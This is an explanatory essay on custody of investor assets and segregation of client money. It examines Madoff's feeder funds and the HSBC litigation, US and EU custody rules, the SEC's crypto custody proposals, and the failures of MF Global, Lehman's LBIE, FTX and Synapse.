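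The funds could not solve this problem by checking the trading and clearing data themselves. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, only the SEC, the brokers' regulator, NASDAQ and the clearing organization had access to the data, and the funds, their advisers and their auditors could not get it without specific legal authority. The funds could still have asked Madoff to move the shares into an account that their own bank controlled, which he could not have done because he had none. If he refused, they could have withdrawn their money.

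The fund managers had little reason to make that demand. Madoff charged commissions on the supposed trades and let the managers keep the management and performance fees, which was unusually generous. Suppose a feeder fund with $1 billion charges 1% of assets and 20% of gains. If Madoff reports a 10% gain, the managers earn $10 million in management fees and $20 million in performance fees for a year in which he appears to do nearly all the work. They would lose that income if they asked a question that ended the relationship.

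A custodian also had poor incentives, but in its case because the fee was small. If the bank charged the same $1 billion fund 0.05% of assets, it would earn $500,000 a year. That would not pay for much investigation, and it is tiny compared with a possible claim for the full $1 billion.

Madoff also relied on his reputation. He had served on SEC advisory committees and sat on industry boards. When potential investors hesitated, he told them that the SEC had examined his firm. Kotz found that the examinations encouraged more of them to invest, so the SEC's incomplete checks helped bring in the new money the scheme depended on.

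### The funds' and banks' defence

The funds and banks can fairly reply that the SEC, which had legal powers they lacked, examined Madoff several times and did not find the fraud. His firm was a registered broker and a member of the depository, and US brokers routinely hold securities for their customers, so appointing one as sub-custodian was not suspicious in itself. A bank that appointed his firm can also argue that it agreed to keep records and take reasonable care, not to insure investors against a crime by Madoff, whom the feeder funds had chosen as their manager.

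HSBC hired the accounting firm KPMG to review Madoff's operations in 2005 and again in 2008. KPMG warned of fraud risks but did not conclude that a fraud was taking place, and the bank left the arrangement as it was.

Other private firms had no special powers either, but Kotz found that many had done basic checks and decided against investing. Some did not believe that such a common strategy could produce Madoff's returns. Others could find no sign of anyone on the other side of his options trades. Their decision was easier than the banks', because an investor can decline to invest on suspicion alone, whereas a custodian needs evidence to accuse a client's manager of fraud. But a custodian can also resign or insist on holding the assets itself.

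The funds had no access to clearing data, which is a good defense against the charge that they should have proved the shares were missing. But it does little to answer investors who relied on a bank's name as custodian when the bank had never held the shares.

### The litigation since 2009

Herald sued HSBC's Luxembourg unit in 2009, accusing it of failing in its duties as custodian, according to court documents cited in Insurance Journal's *HSBC to Take $1.1 Billion Hit After Luxembourg Court Ruling* (2025). Herald, now in liquidation, wants HSBC to either return $2.5 billion in securities and cash or pay $5.6 billion in damages, plus interest in either case, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Credit and investigations*.

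The claim for the securities is odd because a custodian's basic duty is to return what it holds for a client, but the shares on Herald's statements had never existed. If the duty applies anyway, the bank, as the named custodian, has to pay their value and bear the loss.

On 24 October 2025 Luxembourg's Court of Cassation, its highest court for such cases, rejected HSBC's appeal over the securities but accepted its appeal over the cash. HSBC said in its *Update on Herald Fund SPC litigation relating to the Madoff fraud* (2025) that the unit would bring a second appeal before the Luxembourg Court of Appeal. The bank set aside $1.1 billion, which it estimated would lower its main capital ratio by about 0.15 percentage points, according to Bloomberg Law's *HSBC Takes $1.1 Billion Hit on Madoff Fraud Litigation* (2025). HSBC warned that the final cost could be very different. Liability gives a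 custodian a reason to check what it signs for, but probably a weak one when payment is threatened some 17 years after the fraud collapsed.

Feeder funds have also tried to recover money they paid to investors who withdrew before the collapse. US bankruptcy law protects many completed payments on securities transactions from being reversed, and an appeals court held that this protection barred $6 billion of the funds' claims. Law360's *High Court Won't Hear Madoff Feeder Funds' Clawback Appeal* reports that the US Supreme Court has since declined to hear their challenge.

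The trustee recovering money for the customers of Madoff's firm is still pursuing billions of dollars from more than two dozen parties. In April 2026, a New York bankruptcy judge decided it was too early for a hearing on how to trace those payments (Archer, 2026, *Judge Holds Off Hearing On Madoff Cash Tracing Methods*). Tracing is difficult because Madoff pooled his clients' money in one bank account, where one client's dollars were indistinguishable from another's.

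## What the law requires of an outside custodian

In the United States, an adviser's own firm can still legally hold clients' shares, as Madoff's did. The SEC regulates this through rule 206(4)-2, usually called the custody rule. The rule dates from 1962, according to National Law Review's *Hold on! SEC Proposes Updates to Custody Rules*, and the SEC tightened it in December 2009 after Madoff's fraud and several smaller ones. Advisers who hold client assets now face extra checks, but the SEC only encourages them to use an unrelated bank.

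### Who has custody and who may hold the assets

An adviser *has custody* if it holds client funds or securities, or has authority to obtain possession of them. This includes an adviser that is trustee of a client's family trust, has a power of attorney to withdraw a client's money, or can deduct its own fees from a client's account. Since 2009 an adviser has also had custody when a *related person* holds client assets in connection with the adviser's advice. A related person is a company that controls the adviser, that the adviser controls, or that has the same owner.

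An adviser with custody of client assets must generally keep them with a *qualified custodian*. This can be a bank, a registered broker-dealer, a futures broker or one of certain foreign financial institutions. All are regulated, but the definition does not require them to be independent of the adviser. Madoff's firm, for example, qualified because it was a registered broker-dealer.

The custodian must keep the assets in a separate account in the client's name, or in an account that contains only the assets of the adviser's clients. This limits commingling with the adviser's own money. If the custodian is unrelated to the adviser, these requirements also create an independent record that the adviser cannot edit.

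### Statements and surprise examinations

The custodian must send each client a statement at least once a quarter, and the adviser must inquire whether it does so. Before 2009, an adviser could send its own statements instead if an accountant made a surprise check once a year. The SEC removed that option when it adopted the new rule, because statements sent directly by the custodian are more trustworthy (SEC, 2010). An adviser can meet the inquiry requirement by getting a copy of each statement the client receives. Finding the statement on the custodian's website is not enough, because that shows only that the client could have read it.

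An adviser that also sends its own statements must urge clients to compare them with the custodian's. The rule ensures that clients receive the custodian's statements directly, but it leaves the comparison to the client, who may not make it.

An honest custodian will also carry out a withdrawal that the adviser has authority to order. In one case the SEC settled in 2009, an advisory firm's owner took more than $400,000 from a client's account over nearly a year and falsified the client's statements, even though an independent custodian held the assets the whole time.

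The *surprise examination* is meant for such cases. An independent accountant verifies once a year, at a time he chooses, that the clients' assets exist. He must tell the SEC within one business day if he finds a material discrepancy. If he resigns or the adviser dismisses him, he has four business days to file a public statement describing any problems with the examination that contributed to his departure. This makes it harder for an adviser to quietly dismiss an accountant who raises problems.

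In the examination, the accountant makes the comparison that clients may neglect, but may not cover every client, because the adviser draws up the client list. The SEC allowed 0.02 hours, or 72 seconds, per client for drawing up the list. A dishonest adviser could leave off the clients he had robbed, much as Madoff understated his number of clients to examiners. Those clients would have only the custodian's statements to protect them.

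Before the 2009 changes, accountants could skip certain *privately offered securities*, such as stakes in private companies, whose ownership is recorded only in the issuer's books. They now have to check these with the issuer.

The SEC first proposed examinations for an estimated 9,575 advisers. It received more than 1,300 comment letters, about 1,100 of them form letters or close copies from small firms. Many of these firms had custody only because they deducted fees, and the SEC exempted advisers that had custody only for that reason. It reasoned that an examination checks whether assets exist, not whether a fee is correct, and that clients can see the fee on the custodian's statement. The exemption left an estimated 1,859 advisers subject to examination, compared with 190 examined in 2008.

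### When the custodian belongs to the adviser

In 2009 the SEC asked whether it should ban advisers from using their own firms as custodians. Some commenters supported a ban. Others replied that small investors often buy advice and brokerage as a package from one company, and that a ban could make these accounts unavailable. The SEC accepted this argument and did not impose a ban, though it called independent custody a "best practice". It expected 337 advisers to go on holding client assets themselves or through a related firm.

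When the custodian is the adviser or its sister company, a statement sent directly from the custodian to the client proves little. The same is true of the custodian's reply to an accountant who writes for confirmation.

The SEC therefore also required an annual *internal control report*, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on whether the custodian's safeguards work. For this report, the accountant must verify that the custodian's records reconcile with those of an unrelated custodian, such as the Depository Trust Company. FTI made essentially this comparison after Madoff's collapse, and an honest accountant who makes it today should find a gap like Madoff's within a year.

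The accountant can verify the depository data by getting confirmation directly from the depository or by testing whether the data in the firm's own reconciliation are genuine and unaltered. The second method is weaker because the data have passed through the firm.

A related custodian can also be *operationally independent* if, among other things, it has its own premises and supervisors and the adviser's staff cannot reach the assets. An adviser that has custody only because of its link to such a custodian can skip the surprise examination but still needs the control report. Commenters had argued that theft would then require collusion, much as it would between unrelated companies. That seems too generous, because a common owner can pressure both firms and so make their choices more correlated. The SEC kept the control report requirement for much the same reason.

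### The audit route for private funds

A private fund pools the money of many investors, and its adviser usually has custody because it controls the fund. The adviser can have the fund audited every year and send the audited accounts to investors within 120 days of the year's end, instead of arranging custodian statements and a surprise examination.

An audit covers more than a surprise examination because the auditor also tests valuations, income and expenses. The adviser cannot predict which transactions the auditor will pick, so some of the surprise remains. But the investors no longer see any record from the custodian. The SEC admitted that this might leave them with too little protection and asked its staff to look for a remedy.

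The 2009 changes require a further audit when a fund closes, because its assets are then especially easy to steal. They also stop an adviser from satisfying the rule by sending a fund's accounts only to other funds that the adviser controls.

### Costs and evidence

The SEC estimated that a surprise examination costs $125,000 where a related firm is custodian. The advisers due for examination had an average of 2,315 clients, so the cost is about $54 per client. If all 337 advisers with their own or related custodians needed one, they would pay a total of about $42 million a year, not including the cost of the control reports. The SEC described the benefits as substantial but hard to quantify, and no commenter sent data on them.

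There is little direct evidence that custody rules deter fraud. *Predicting fraud by investment managers* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2012), the best-known study of fraud by US investment advisers, instead examines whether investors can predict fraud from the disclosures that advisers must file with the SEC. An investor who avoided the 5% of firms with the highest predicted risk would have avoided 29% of the fraud cases and over 40% of the money lost. Past violations, conflicts of interest and disclosures about monitoring all helped to predict fraud.

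Custody apparently did not predict fraud. AnalystPrep's *Predicting Fraud by Investment Managers*, a set of study notes on the paper, lists it among the variables with no significant predictive power. This could mean that custody is harmless, but it could equally mean that existing checks on advisers with custody offset the added temptation. Predictive power alone cannot show which explanation is right. A better test would compare the change in fraud after 2009 at advisers who became subject to examinations with the change at those who did not.

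*Trust Busting*, a study of how clients reacted to Madoff's collapse, found larger withdrawals from advisers who had custody of their clients' assets. This suggests that clients saw custody as a danger, but it doesn't show whether the rule makes them safer.

The stronger argument for the rule rests on individual cases such as Madoff's fraud, which a comparison with the depository's records would have exposed. A dishonest adviser has reason to fear that comparison, but nobody seems to have measured how many advisers it deters.

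### The European depositary

The European Union gives more of the checking to the custodian. Its Alternative Investment Fund Managers Directive of 2011 covers hedge funds, private equity and similar funds. It requires each fund that an EU manager runs in the EU to have a single *depositary*, usually a bank. The manager may not be the depositary for its own fund, but a sister company may, subject to safeguards, so the EU does not require complete independence either. A 2014 directive imposes similar duties for funds sold to ordinary savers.

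The depositary must monitor the fund's cash. It checks that investors' payments have arrived in accounts opened for the fund, and it reconciles cash movements, normally every day. If a manager diverts a subscription of 2 million to his own company, the depositary should see an investor's order with no matching receipt in the fund's account.

The custodian must also hold the fund's shares and bonds where they can be held in custody. It does not hold other assets, such as buildings or stakes in private companies, but must verify that the fund owns them and keep an up-to-date record of them. It may use documents from the manager to do this, along with any available outside evidence. A forged title deed could therefore still deceive it, particularly in a country with no reliable land register.

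The biggest difference from the US rule is liability. If a share or bond in custody is lost, the depositary must promptly return an identical one or pay its value. It avoids liability only if it proves that the loss was caused by an external event beyond its reasonable control, with consequences it could not have avoided. Appointing a sub-custodian does not normally remove the liability, although for hedge funds and similar funds a written contract can transfer it in limited circumstances. The detailed regulation counts a holding as lost even when the fund's supposed ownership turns out never to have existed, as with a fund whose sub-custodian was Madoff.

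One such loss could far exceed everything a bank earns from the fund, so the bank has good reason to refuse to let a manager use his own firm as sub-custodian, or to check that firm's holdings with the depository. The US rule leaves a custodian's liability for lost assets to contracts and other law.

However, strict liability doesn't cover a fall in the value of an investment that really exists. Funds also have to pay for the risk their depositary takes, and small funds may struggle to find a bank willing to take it. The depositary regime protects only fund investors, whereas the US custody rule also covers clients with individual accounts.

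### Crypto assets and the gap in the market

A custodian of crypto assets mainly has to protect *private keys*, the secret numbers that let their holder transfer the asset. Legal 500's *Keys To The Kingdom* (2026) explains that many traditional custodians lacked the technology for this, and many specialist crypto firms were not legally qualified custodians. An adviser who wanted to buy a token for a client could therefore have no lawful place to keep it.

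In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the custody rule to nearly all client assets, including crypto. Custodians would also have had to compensate clients for losses from their own negligence, which would have moved the United States closer to the European model. Commissioner Mark Uyeda voted to publish the plan. However, Katten's *SEC Proposes Amendments to the Custody Rule* reports that he noted an adviser trading on a crypto platform would often break the new rule, because the platform probably would not qualify as a custodian. Most commenters found the plan too broad, according to Bressler's *Custody Rule or Perhaps the Safeguarding Rule Is Back*. Blockhead's *SEC Acting Chair Signals Potential Rollback of Proposed Crypto Custody Rule* (2025) reports that by March 2025 Uyeda, by then acting chairman, had asked the staff for alternatives. The SEC withdrew the proposal that June.

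On 30 September 2025 the SEC's staff offered a narrower solution in a letter saying they would not recommend action against advisers who kept crypto with *state trust companies*, which hold assets for others under a charter from a US state. Among other conditions, the adviser has to check each year that the state has authorized the company to hold crypto (Davis Polk, *Investment Management Funds Regulatory Update October 2025*, 2025). *SEC Gives Crypto Custody Nod To State Trust Companies* (Keely, 2025) reported that some people praised the letter for giving advisers access to custodians who understand crypto, while others called it an erosion of the custody rules. A state trust company can be fully independent of the adviser, but states supervise these companies to different standards, and a custodian under weak supervision might lose the keys.

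### The October 2026 proposal

On 1 October 2026 the SEC proposed to write the state trust route into its rules and to let advisers hold some crypto assets themselves. Dechert's *Proposed Custody Rules For Investment Advisers And Registered Funds* (2026) reports that the proposal is 760 pages long and contains over 300 requests for comment, with comments due by 7 December. Gesmer Updegrove's *The SEC Wants To Make Crypto Custody Easier* (2026) warns firms that the proposal does not yet allow them to change anything.

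In the proposal, "self-custody" means that the adviser possesses any part of a client's key. Crypto Valley Journal's *SEC proposes crypto custody rules for investment advisers* (2026) reports that crypto investors normally use the word for holding their own assets, and that Commissioner Hester Peirce would have preferred "shelf-custody".

An adviser could use the exception only if no qualified custodian will hold the asset. It would have to determine this in writing beforehand and again every quarter. A&amp;O Shearman's *SEC Proposes Crypto Asset Custody Framework For Investment Advisers And Regulated Funds* (2026) notes that a custodian's high price would not be a valid reason. If a custodian became available, the adviser would have to move the asset there as soon as reasonably practicable. The adviser itself would decide whether a custodian is available, even though it may prefer to keep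 the keys. For mutual funds and other regulated funds, the fund's board would review the adviser's reasoning.

At least two people, one of them a manager, would have to authorize every transfer, according to Legal 500's *SEC Proposes to Modernize Custody Rules, Including as to Crypto Assets* (2026). This should stop a junior employee from leaving with the tokens, but it segregates duties only within one firm, where the second person may well report to the first, as Leeson's clerks did at Barings. The SEC also believes the adviser must have exclusive possession of the keys, which appears to rule out a stronger arrangement in which an outsider holds one part of a split key and can refuse to sign.

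Each client's assets would need their own address on the *blockchain*, the shared public record of who can spend which tokens. Every quarter the client would receive a statement of the address, balance and transactions, with advice to compare them with the blockchain. The adviser cannot edit that record alone and the client can read it directly, so for a client who knows how to look, it is a better check than a statement from an adviser's sister company.

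However, a matching balance does not prove that the tokens belong to that client. Suppose an address holds 500 tokens, and the adviser tells each of two clients that the address is theirs alone. Each client looks it up and finds the 500 tokens listed on their statement, although the adviser owes the two of them 1,000 in total. An accountant with a complete list of clients and addresses would notice the duplicate, but two clients who have never met would not.

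The proposal does require an outside accountant to report on whether the adviser's controls worked throughout a period, first within six months of the adviser taking self-custody and then every year. A report on the controls' design at a single date would not be enough. The adviser and client would also have to agree in writing that the adviser holds the tokens as a *securities intermediary*, a legal status meant to protect the client's claim to them. The SEC considers this agreement critical because clients of a self-custodying adviser lack the insurance-type protection that customers of banks and brokers have.

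These conditions would not cover Bitcoin, Ether or Solana in an ordinary client's account. The adviser rule applies only to "funds or securities", and A&O Shearman reports that the SEC generally regards these three assets as neither. An adviser could therefore face two-person authorization and annual reports for a client's lesser-known token that counts as a security, but not for the same client's Bitcoin. The parallel rule for regulated funds does cover all three.

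### Supporters, critics and the accountants

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, argues that the current rules leave advisers unsure how to hold an asset their clients want. He says custody services for a new token can become available many months after its launch. The SEC (2026) also says the change would give investors more choice. Dechert, whose clients would have to comply, warns of significant costs and technological burdens.

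The argument against the exception is that an adviser can wait for a qualified custodian. If none in the country will hold a token, it may be hard to keep safe, and a client who waits a few months loses only the chance of an early gain. Supporters reply that the early gain can be most of the return in a young market. That is a fair point when the client understands the risk and has asked for the token, but much weaker when the client has left the choice to an adviser who will also hold the keys.

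A less noticed part of the proposal could matter more. The SEC wants to let any independent public accountant examine advisers that hold client assets themselves or through a related custodian, write the control report, or audit a private fund for the purposes of the rule. Since 2009, accountants doing this work have had to be registered with the PCAOB and subject to its regular inspection. The PCAOB regularly inspects only firms that have recently audited a public company, so the requirement probably excludes most one-accountant practices like the one that audited Madoff. According to Proskauer's *SEC Proposes Custody Rule Modernizations For Investment Advisers And Investment Companies* (2026), the SEC wants to drop it because PCAOB inspections focus on public company audits and do not reach work done only for the custody rule. Advisers would have more accountants to choose from and might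 pay less.

Opponents of the requirement made the same point in 2009. The SEC conceded it, but argued that regular inspection would probably improve an accounting firm's other work too. The SEC has since changed its view of whether that indirect benefit is worth the cost, although the facts about inspections have not changed.

Whether to keep the requirement should depend on who holds the assets. If an unrelated bank holds them, a poor accountant is one weak check among several, and the saving may be worthwhile. If the adviser or its sister company is custodian, the accountant may be the only outsider who compares the firm's records with the depository's, and the adviser chooses and pays that accountant. Keeping the requirement only for those advisers would preserve most of its value while exempting private funds whose assets are with independent custodians.

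## Client money: keeping it apart from the firm's own

Brokers, payment companies and exchanges need their clients' money at hand to do their work, so regulators often let them keep control of it. In return, these firms must keep this *client money* in bank accounts separate from their own, a practice called *segregation*.

Segregation matters most when a firm fails. Suppose a broker goes bankrupt with 100 million of its clients' money and 90 million of its own, and owes its other creditors 900 million. If the clients' money is in separate accounts, the clients get all of it back and the other creditors share the 90 million, which pays them 10%. If the broker has mixed the money so thoroughly that nobody can tell whose is whose, the clients and the other creditors may have to share the 190 million, and the clients would get back 19%.

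Segregation gives clients less protection than independent custody. The money may sit at an outside bank, but the firm still tells the bank where to send it and keeps the list of which client owns what. Whether any client money is missing depends on a simple sum:

E = H − R

If the client accounts hold less than the firm owes its clients, some client money is missing. The bank can confirm how much the accounts hold, but it cannot work out how much the firm owes without the firm's list of clients.

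### MF Global

MF Global was a large US futures broker, and many of its customers were Midwestern farmers. Customers who trade futures must put up *margin*, a deposit against possible losses, which the broker has to keep segregated. R changes throughout the day as prices move, so brokers add some of their own money to the customer accounts as a cushion and may lawfully withdraw it later. The cushion protects customers, but it also makes withdrawals from their accounts routine, and each withdrawal is legal only if the broker has calculated R correctly.

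Under Jon Corzine, its chief executive from March 2010, MF Global built up a position of nearly $7 billion in European government bonds, more than four and a half times its equity. As the European debt crisis worsened, the firm had to put up more and more cash against the bonds. On 24 October 2011 the rating agency Moody's downgraded its parent company, and the next day the parent announced a quarterly loss of over $191 million. Customers began to withdraw their money.

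The fullest account of the following days is the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties*, which the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), filed in 2013. Its claims are allegations, though many rest on recorded phone calls. Corzine settled in 2017 and paid a $5 million penalty.

On Wednesday 26 October the assistant treasurer, Edith O'Brien, had a report showing an excess of almost $300 million in the customer accounts. Her department moved more than $500 million out of them that day to meet the firm's own needs. She expected the money back by evening, but only part of it came back. The firm told its regulators it had ended the day with an excess of $116 million. That figure left out $415 million of customer account transfers that staff had not properly recorded.

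| Close of business | Excess MF Global reported | Position according to the CFTC |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 26 October | $116 million | short by over $298 million |
| Thursday 27 October | over $200 million | short by over $413 million |
| Friday 28 October | no report by Sunday afternoon | short by about $900 million |

Thursday's figure included a manual addition of $540 million, which O'Brien's staff requested without supplying any documents. MF Global had separate departments for moving money and reporting it, as segregation of duties requires, but the reporting department added the amount on the word of the department that moved the money.

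Two banks came close to stopping the transfers. On Thursday BNY Mellon asked whether a transfer of $325 million out of a customer account would comply with the rules. O'Brien replied, wrongly, that the money did not have to be segregated during the day, and the bank let the transfer proceed. On Friday JPMorgan would not help MF Global sell assets until the firm covered overdrafts of $134 million, mostly at its British affiliate. O'Brien moved $200 million from a customer account at JPMorgan to the firm's own account there and sent $175 million on to the affiliate. JPMorgan noticed where the money had come from and asked for a signed letter saying that the transfers were lawful, but nobody at MF Global signed it.

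Both banks could see the name on the account and the money leaving it, but they had to ask the firm whether it was taking its own cushion or its customers' money. JPMorgan was also badly placed to press the firm for an answer, because it was the creditor receiving the payment.

Some of this may have been confusion. The court appointed James Giddens as MF Global's trustee to recover the customers' property, and his *Status Update From The Office Of James W. Giddens* (2012) describes a firm that could not track its own money. His investigators had to examine 840 cash transfers of more than $10 million each, spread over 47 bank accounts at eight institutions. Staff could not see the balances during the day and may not have noticed the shortfall when it began. That is plausible for Wednesday, but by Friday morning, according to the CFTC, O'Brien knew that the accounts were hundreds of millions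 of dollars short, and the transfers continued all day.

### The foreign accounts and the recovery

MF Global's missing customer money came to about $1.6 billion. According to the trustee's *James W. Giddens, Trustee for the Liquidation of MF Global Inc., Submits* (2012), about $900 million of the shortfall was in domestic accounts and $700 million belonged to customers who traded on foreign exchanges.

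The rules for foreign trading were looser. A broker could use an "alternative method" that based R on the margin a customer's positions needed, adjusted for gains and losses, rather than on everything the customer had deposited. If a customer deposited 100 and needed 30 as margin, with no gains or losses, the broker owed her 100 but had to set aside only 30 and could lawfully use the other 70. Reed Smith's *The Swap Report* (2012) explains that this method let MF Global believe it had hundreds of millions of dollars to spare when the accounts were in or close to deficit.

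MF Global's finance chief saw the danger, and the firm adopted a stricter policy at her suggestion. It could use foreign customers' money overnight only up to the amount of its own cash in the domestic customer accounts. The firm broke this policy on at least five business days in October 2011. No outsider enforced it, and Corzine received reports of the breaches.

Customers eventually recovered everything, but it took years. SIPC's *Customers See Full Assets Restored as MF Global Liquidation Ends* puts the payments to them at about $6.9 billion, or 100% of allowed claims. Customers trading in the United States had 72% of their segregated property back by January 2012 and 89% by June 2013, and the final payments began only in April 2014. The trustee had said that full repayment would depend on a lawsuit in Britain, recoveries from third parties and a share of the firm's unsegregated property.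 The recovery shows that customers had a strong legal claim and a determined trustee, but it isn't evidence that segregation worked, since a farmer with properly segregated money would have had it back within weeks.

The CFTC rewrote its rules in November 2013 and abolished the alternative method. JD Supra's *CFTC adopts enhanced customer protection* describes how the new rules also made brokers publish their daily segregation figures online and warn regulators earlier of trouble. To withdraw more than a quarter of its cushion in one day for its own purposes, a broker now needs a senior officer's written approval and must notify the CFTC. On the Wednesday when MF Global's shortfall began, that threshold would have been about $75 million, and $500 million left. The approving officer there might have been Corzine himself, so the notice to the regulator is the more valuable requirement.

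Customers in a pooled account are also exposed to one another. When one loses money and is slow to put up more margin, other customers' money covers the gap. Brokers must now cover that gap with their own money by 6 p.m. on the next business day. The CFTC first proposed making brokers cover such gaps at all times but softened the rule after industry criticism, according to Energy Risk's *CFTC backs down on FCM residual interest rule*.

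None of these rules helps if H itself is false, as it was at Peregrine, a futures broker whose owner forged its bank statements.

### Lehman Brothers International (Europe)

Lehman's main European company, LBIE, entered administration, a British insolvency procedure, on Monday 15 September 2008. Its client money was in disorder for three reasons.

British rules offered two ways of segregating client money. Under the "normal approach", a client's payment goes directly into a client account. Under the "alternative approach", which LBIE used, it goes first into the firm's own house account. Each morning the firm works out what it owed its clients at the close of the previous business day and moves money to or from the client accounts to match. If a client pays in 5 million on a Monday, it stays with the firm's own money until Tuesday morning. This is practical for a bank that handles thousands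 of payments in many currencies, but the client accounts are always a day behind. LBIE made its last adjustment on a Friday, using Thursday's figures, and failed the following Monday. Money that clients had paid in since Thursday's close was still in the house accounts.

Second, LBIE left some clients out of R altogether. It held money for other Lehman companies but never treated it as client money. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2012) notes that LBIE failed to identify and segregate large sums. A daily reconciliation could not reveal this because it compared the client accounts with a total that was too low.

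Third, LBIE had placed nearly half of the money it did segregate, about $1 billion, with Lehman Brothers Bankhaus, a German bank in the same group. Bankhaus failed along with the group, and clients could not get at the money even though it was in a correctly labelled client account, apart from LBIE's own funds. British regulators later barred firms from depositing more than 20% of their client money with banks in their own group.

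The administrators had to decide who could share in what remained, and the dispute reached the UK Supreme Court. Client money is held in *trust*, so it belongs to the clients and the firm's other creditors have no right to it. Clients whose money LBIE had segregated argued that under the alternative approach the trust began only when the firm set the money aside. In February 2012 the judges unanimously rejected this argument and held that the trust begins when the firm receives the money (Clifford Chance, *Supreme Court decision on Lehman client money opens the door for recovery*, 2012). They reasoned that a client's protection would otherwise be arbitrary and depend on the firm's own practices (Hamilton, *In Lehman Brothers Proceeding*, 2012).

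The judges split three to two on how to share the money. The majority, Lords Clarke, Dyson and Collins (Al-Attar, 2012, *Lehman Brothers International Europe*), held that clients share the pool according to what the firm should have segregated for them. Suppose LBIE owes Anna 100 and Boris 100 but has segregated only Anna's money. Under the majority's rule, each gets 50. If only segregated clients could share the pool, Anna would get 100 and Boris would get nothing from it. The majority also held that the pool includes any client money still identifiable in the house accounts. If the administrators can trace 60 of Boris's money there, the pool rises to 160 and each client gets 80.

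Anna can reasonably complain that she loses 20 because the firm mishandled another client's money. But she had no way of knowing that the firm had segregated her money and not his, so she did nothing to earn better treatment. The majority's answer is therefore fairer, though slower. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* points out that disputes over what was in the house accounts would delay payment to every client, and that each claimant would have to prove a contractual right to segregation.

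LBIE turned out to have enough assets to pay its ordinary creditors in full, with interest. Segregation is supposed to protect clients' money even when a failed firm can't do that.

### FTX

MF Global and LBIE had client accounts and misused or neglected them. FTX.com, the main international exchange of the FTX group, mixed customers' deposits with company money from the beginning.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX in 2019, also controlled Alameda Research, a firm that traded on the exchange. FTX at first had no bank account of its own, so it told customers to send dollars to accounts belonging to Alameda and, later, to an Alameda company called North Dimension. When a customer wired $10,000, FTX added $10,000 to her balance on the exchange, but the money went to Alameda. FTX recorded what Alameda owed it in an internal account. Nick Leeson had hidden his losses at Barings in an obscure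 account, and US regulators alleged something similar at FTX. They said that in 2022 FTX moved about $8 billion of Alameda's debt to an account that did not carry Alameda's name.

Alameda could also take customers' money directly through the exchange. FTX's software normally stopped customers from withdrawing more than they had, and sold their positions if their collateral fell too low. Gary Wang, a co-founder who had written much of the code, testified at Bankman-Fried's trial that Alameda's account was exempt. Its balance could go below zero, it had a $65 billion credit line, and its positions were not sold automatically. Any money it withdrew beyond its balance had to come from others on the exchange. Customers could not see the exemption because it was in FTX's private code.

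FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The Block's *FTX.com exchange owed customers $8.7 billion, debtors say* reports that John Ray, who took over as chief executive, accused former executives of commingling customers' deposits from the exchange's start. Unchained, a crypto news site, reports that over $6.4 billion of the $8.7 billion was ordinary currency and *stablecoins*, tokens meant to hold a fixed value, that the group had misappropriated.

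Bankman-Fried blamed poor accounting. Ray's second report contradicts this and describes knowing misuse, as the crypto critic White observed. Ray had a reason to present the former executives' conduct badly, because he was seeking to recover money from them. But a jury reached the same view in November 2023, and Bankman-Fried received a 25-year sentence. The exemption for Alameda is also hard to explain as an accounting error, because a programmer had to write it.

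FTX's banks kept independent records of the deposits, but an auditor who wrote to a bank about a North Dimension account would have received a true balance under a name that did not suggest customer money. Finance Magnates' *FTX Bankruptcy Team Releases Second Investigative Report; $7B Recovered* reports that Ray also accused the executives of lying to the banks and auditors and signing false documents. US futures rules reduce this risk by requiring brokers to label customer accounts as such, so the bank knows the money is not the firm's own.

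FTX's bankruptcy plan pays most customers more than their balances were worth in dollars on the day the firm failed. Bitcoin was worth about $17,000 that day and later rose far higher, so a customer who had held one would have been much better off getting the coin back.

### Two FTX companies that kept customers' money safe

Customers of two companies that FTX had bought fared better. One was the Japanese exchange Liquid, which became part of FTX Japan in 2022. Japan had tightened its law after several exchanges lost customers' coins. Exchanges there must place customers' cash in trust with an outside institution and keep customers' crypto apart from their own, with at least 95% of it in offline wallets. FTX Japan froze withdrawals in November 2022 but began letting customers withdraw their assets the following February, while customers of FTX.com were still waiting.

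The other was LedgerX, a US derivatives exchange and clearinghouse under CFTC supervision. It stayed out of the bankruptcy, and the CFTC's chairman told the Senate that its customers' property was secure. FTX's administrators sold LedgerX in 2023 for about $50 million. The journalists Castor and Gerard write that customers' funds were also properly segregated in Singapore and Cyprus.

The comparison is attractive because these companies had the same ultimate owner as FTX.com and faced the same crisis at the same time. If strict rules made no difference, Bankman-Fried's group would probably have emptied these companies too.

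But they differed from FTX.com in many ways besides the law. Both had their own staff, systems and bank accounts before FTX bought them, so their customers' money had never gone through Alameda. LedgerX required customers to put up the full collateral for their trades, which removed one reason for customers' money to move. FTX owned LedgerX for about a year before the collapse and the Japanese company for about seven months, which left little time to weaken their controls. Both were also much smaller than FTX.com.

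The protected customers may also have been safer because other customers' money was unprotected. Alameda could easily take billions from FTX.com, so it didn't need to get past a Japanese trustee or deceive the CFTC. If every FTX company had segregated its customers' money, each would have been under more pressure. US law had protected MF Global's customer accounts for years, but that protection failed within three days once the firm had nowhere else to find cash.

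The comparison is therefore fair evidence that a dishonest owner can fail to reach segregated money, at least for a time. It is weak evidence of how often segregation would protect the money if the owner had no other money that was easier to take. The Japanese case suggests that an outside trustee for the cash adds protection, because the exchange could not move the cash alone.

### Synapse

Synapse was a San Francisco company that connected finance apps to banks. A customer of an app such as Yotta saw a balance on her phone, while one of several outside partner banks held her money in a pooled account "for the benefit of" many customers. Synapse kept the ledger of who owned the money, but the ledger was unreliable.

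Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, and its partner banks lost access to its systems. In June, the trustee, Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), reported that banks doubted Synapse's ledger and had found unexpected shortfalls in the pooled accounts (Synapse trustee, 2024). The banks also had no arrangements for sharing data with each other. PYMNTS reported that one of them, Evolve, found the ledger hard to interpret and could not match its deposits to it, and that Synapse had dismissed everyone who understood it. The banks paused payments, and about 85,000 Yotta customers could not get into their accounts.

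In McWilliams's early count, reported by Banking Dive, the banks held roughly $180 million and customers were owed $265 million, a shortfall of $85 million. PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal* later put the amount held in May 2024 at about $219 million and the shortfall at between $65 million and $95 million. That $30 million range shows how little the records agreed. McWilliams had no money to investigate further. In January 2025 the Synapse trustee (2025) wrote that the shortfall seemed to predate the bankruptcy but that nobody had clearly established its source.

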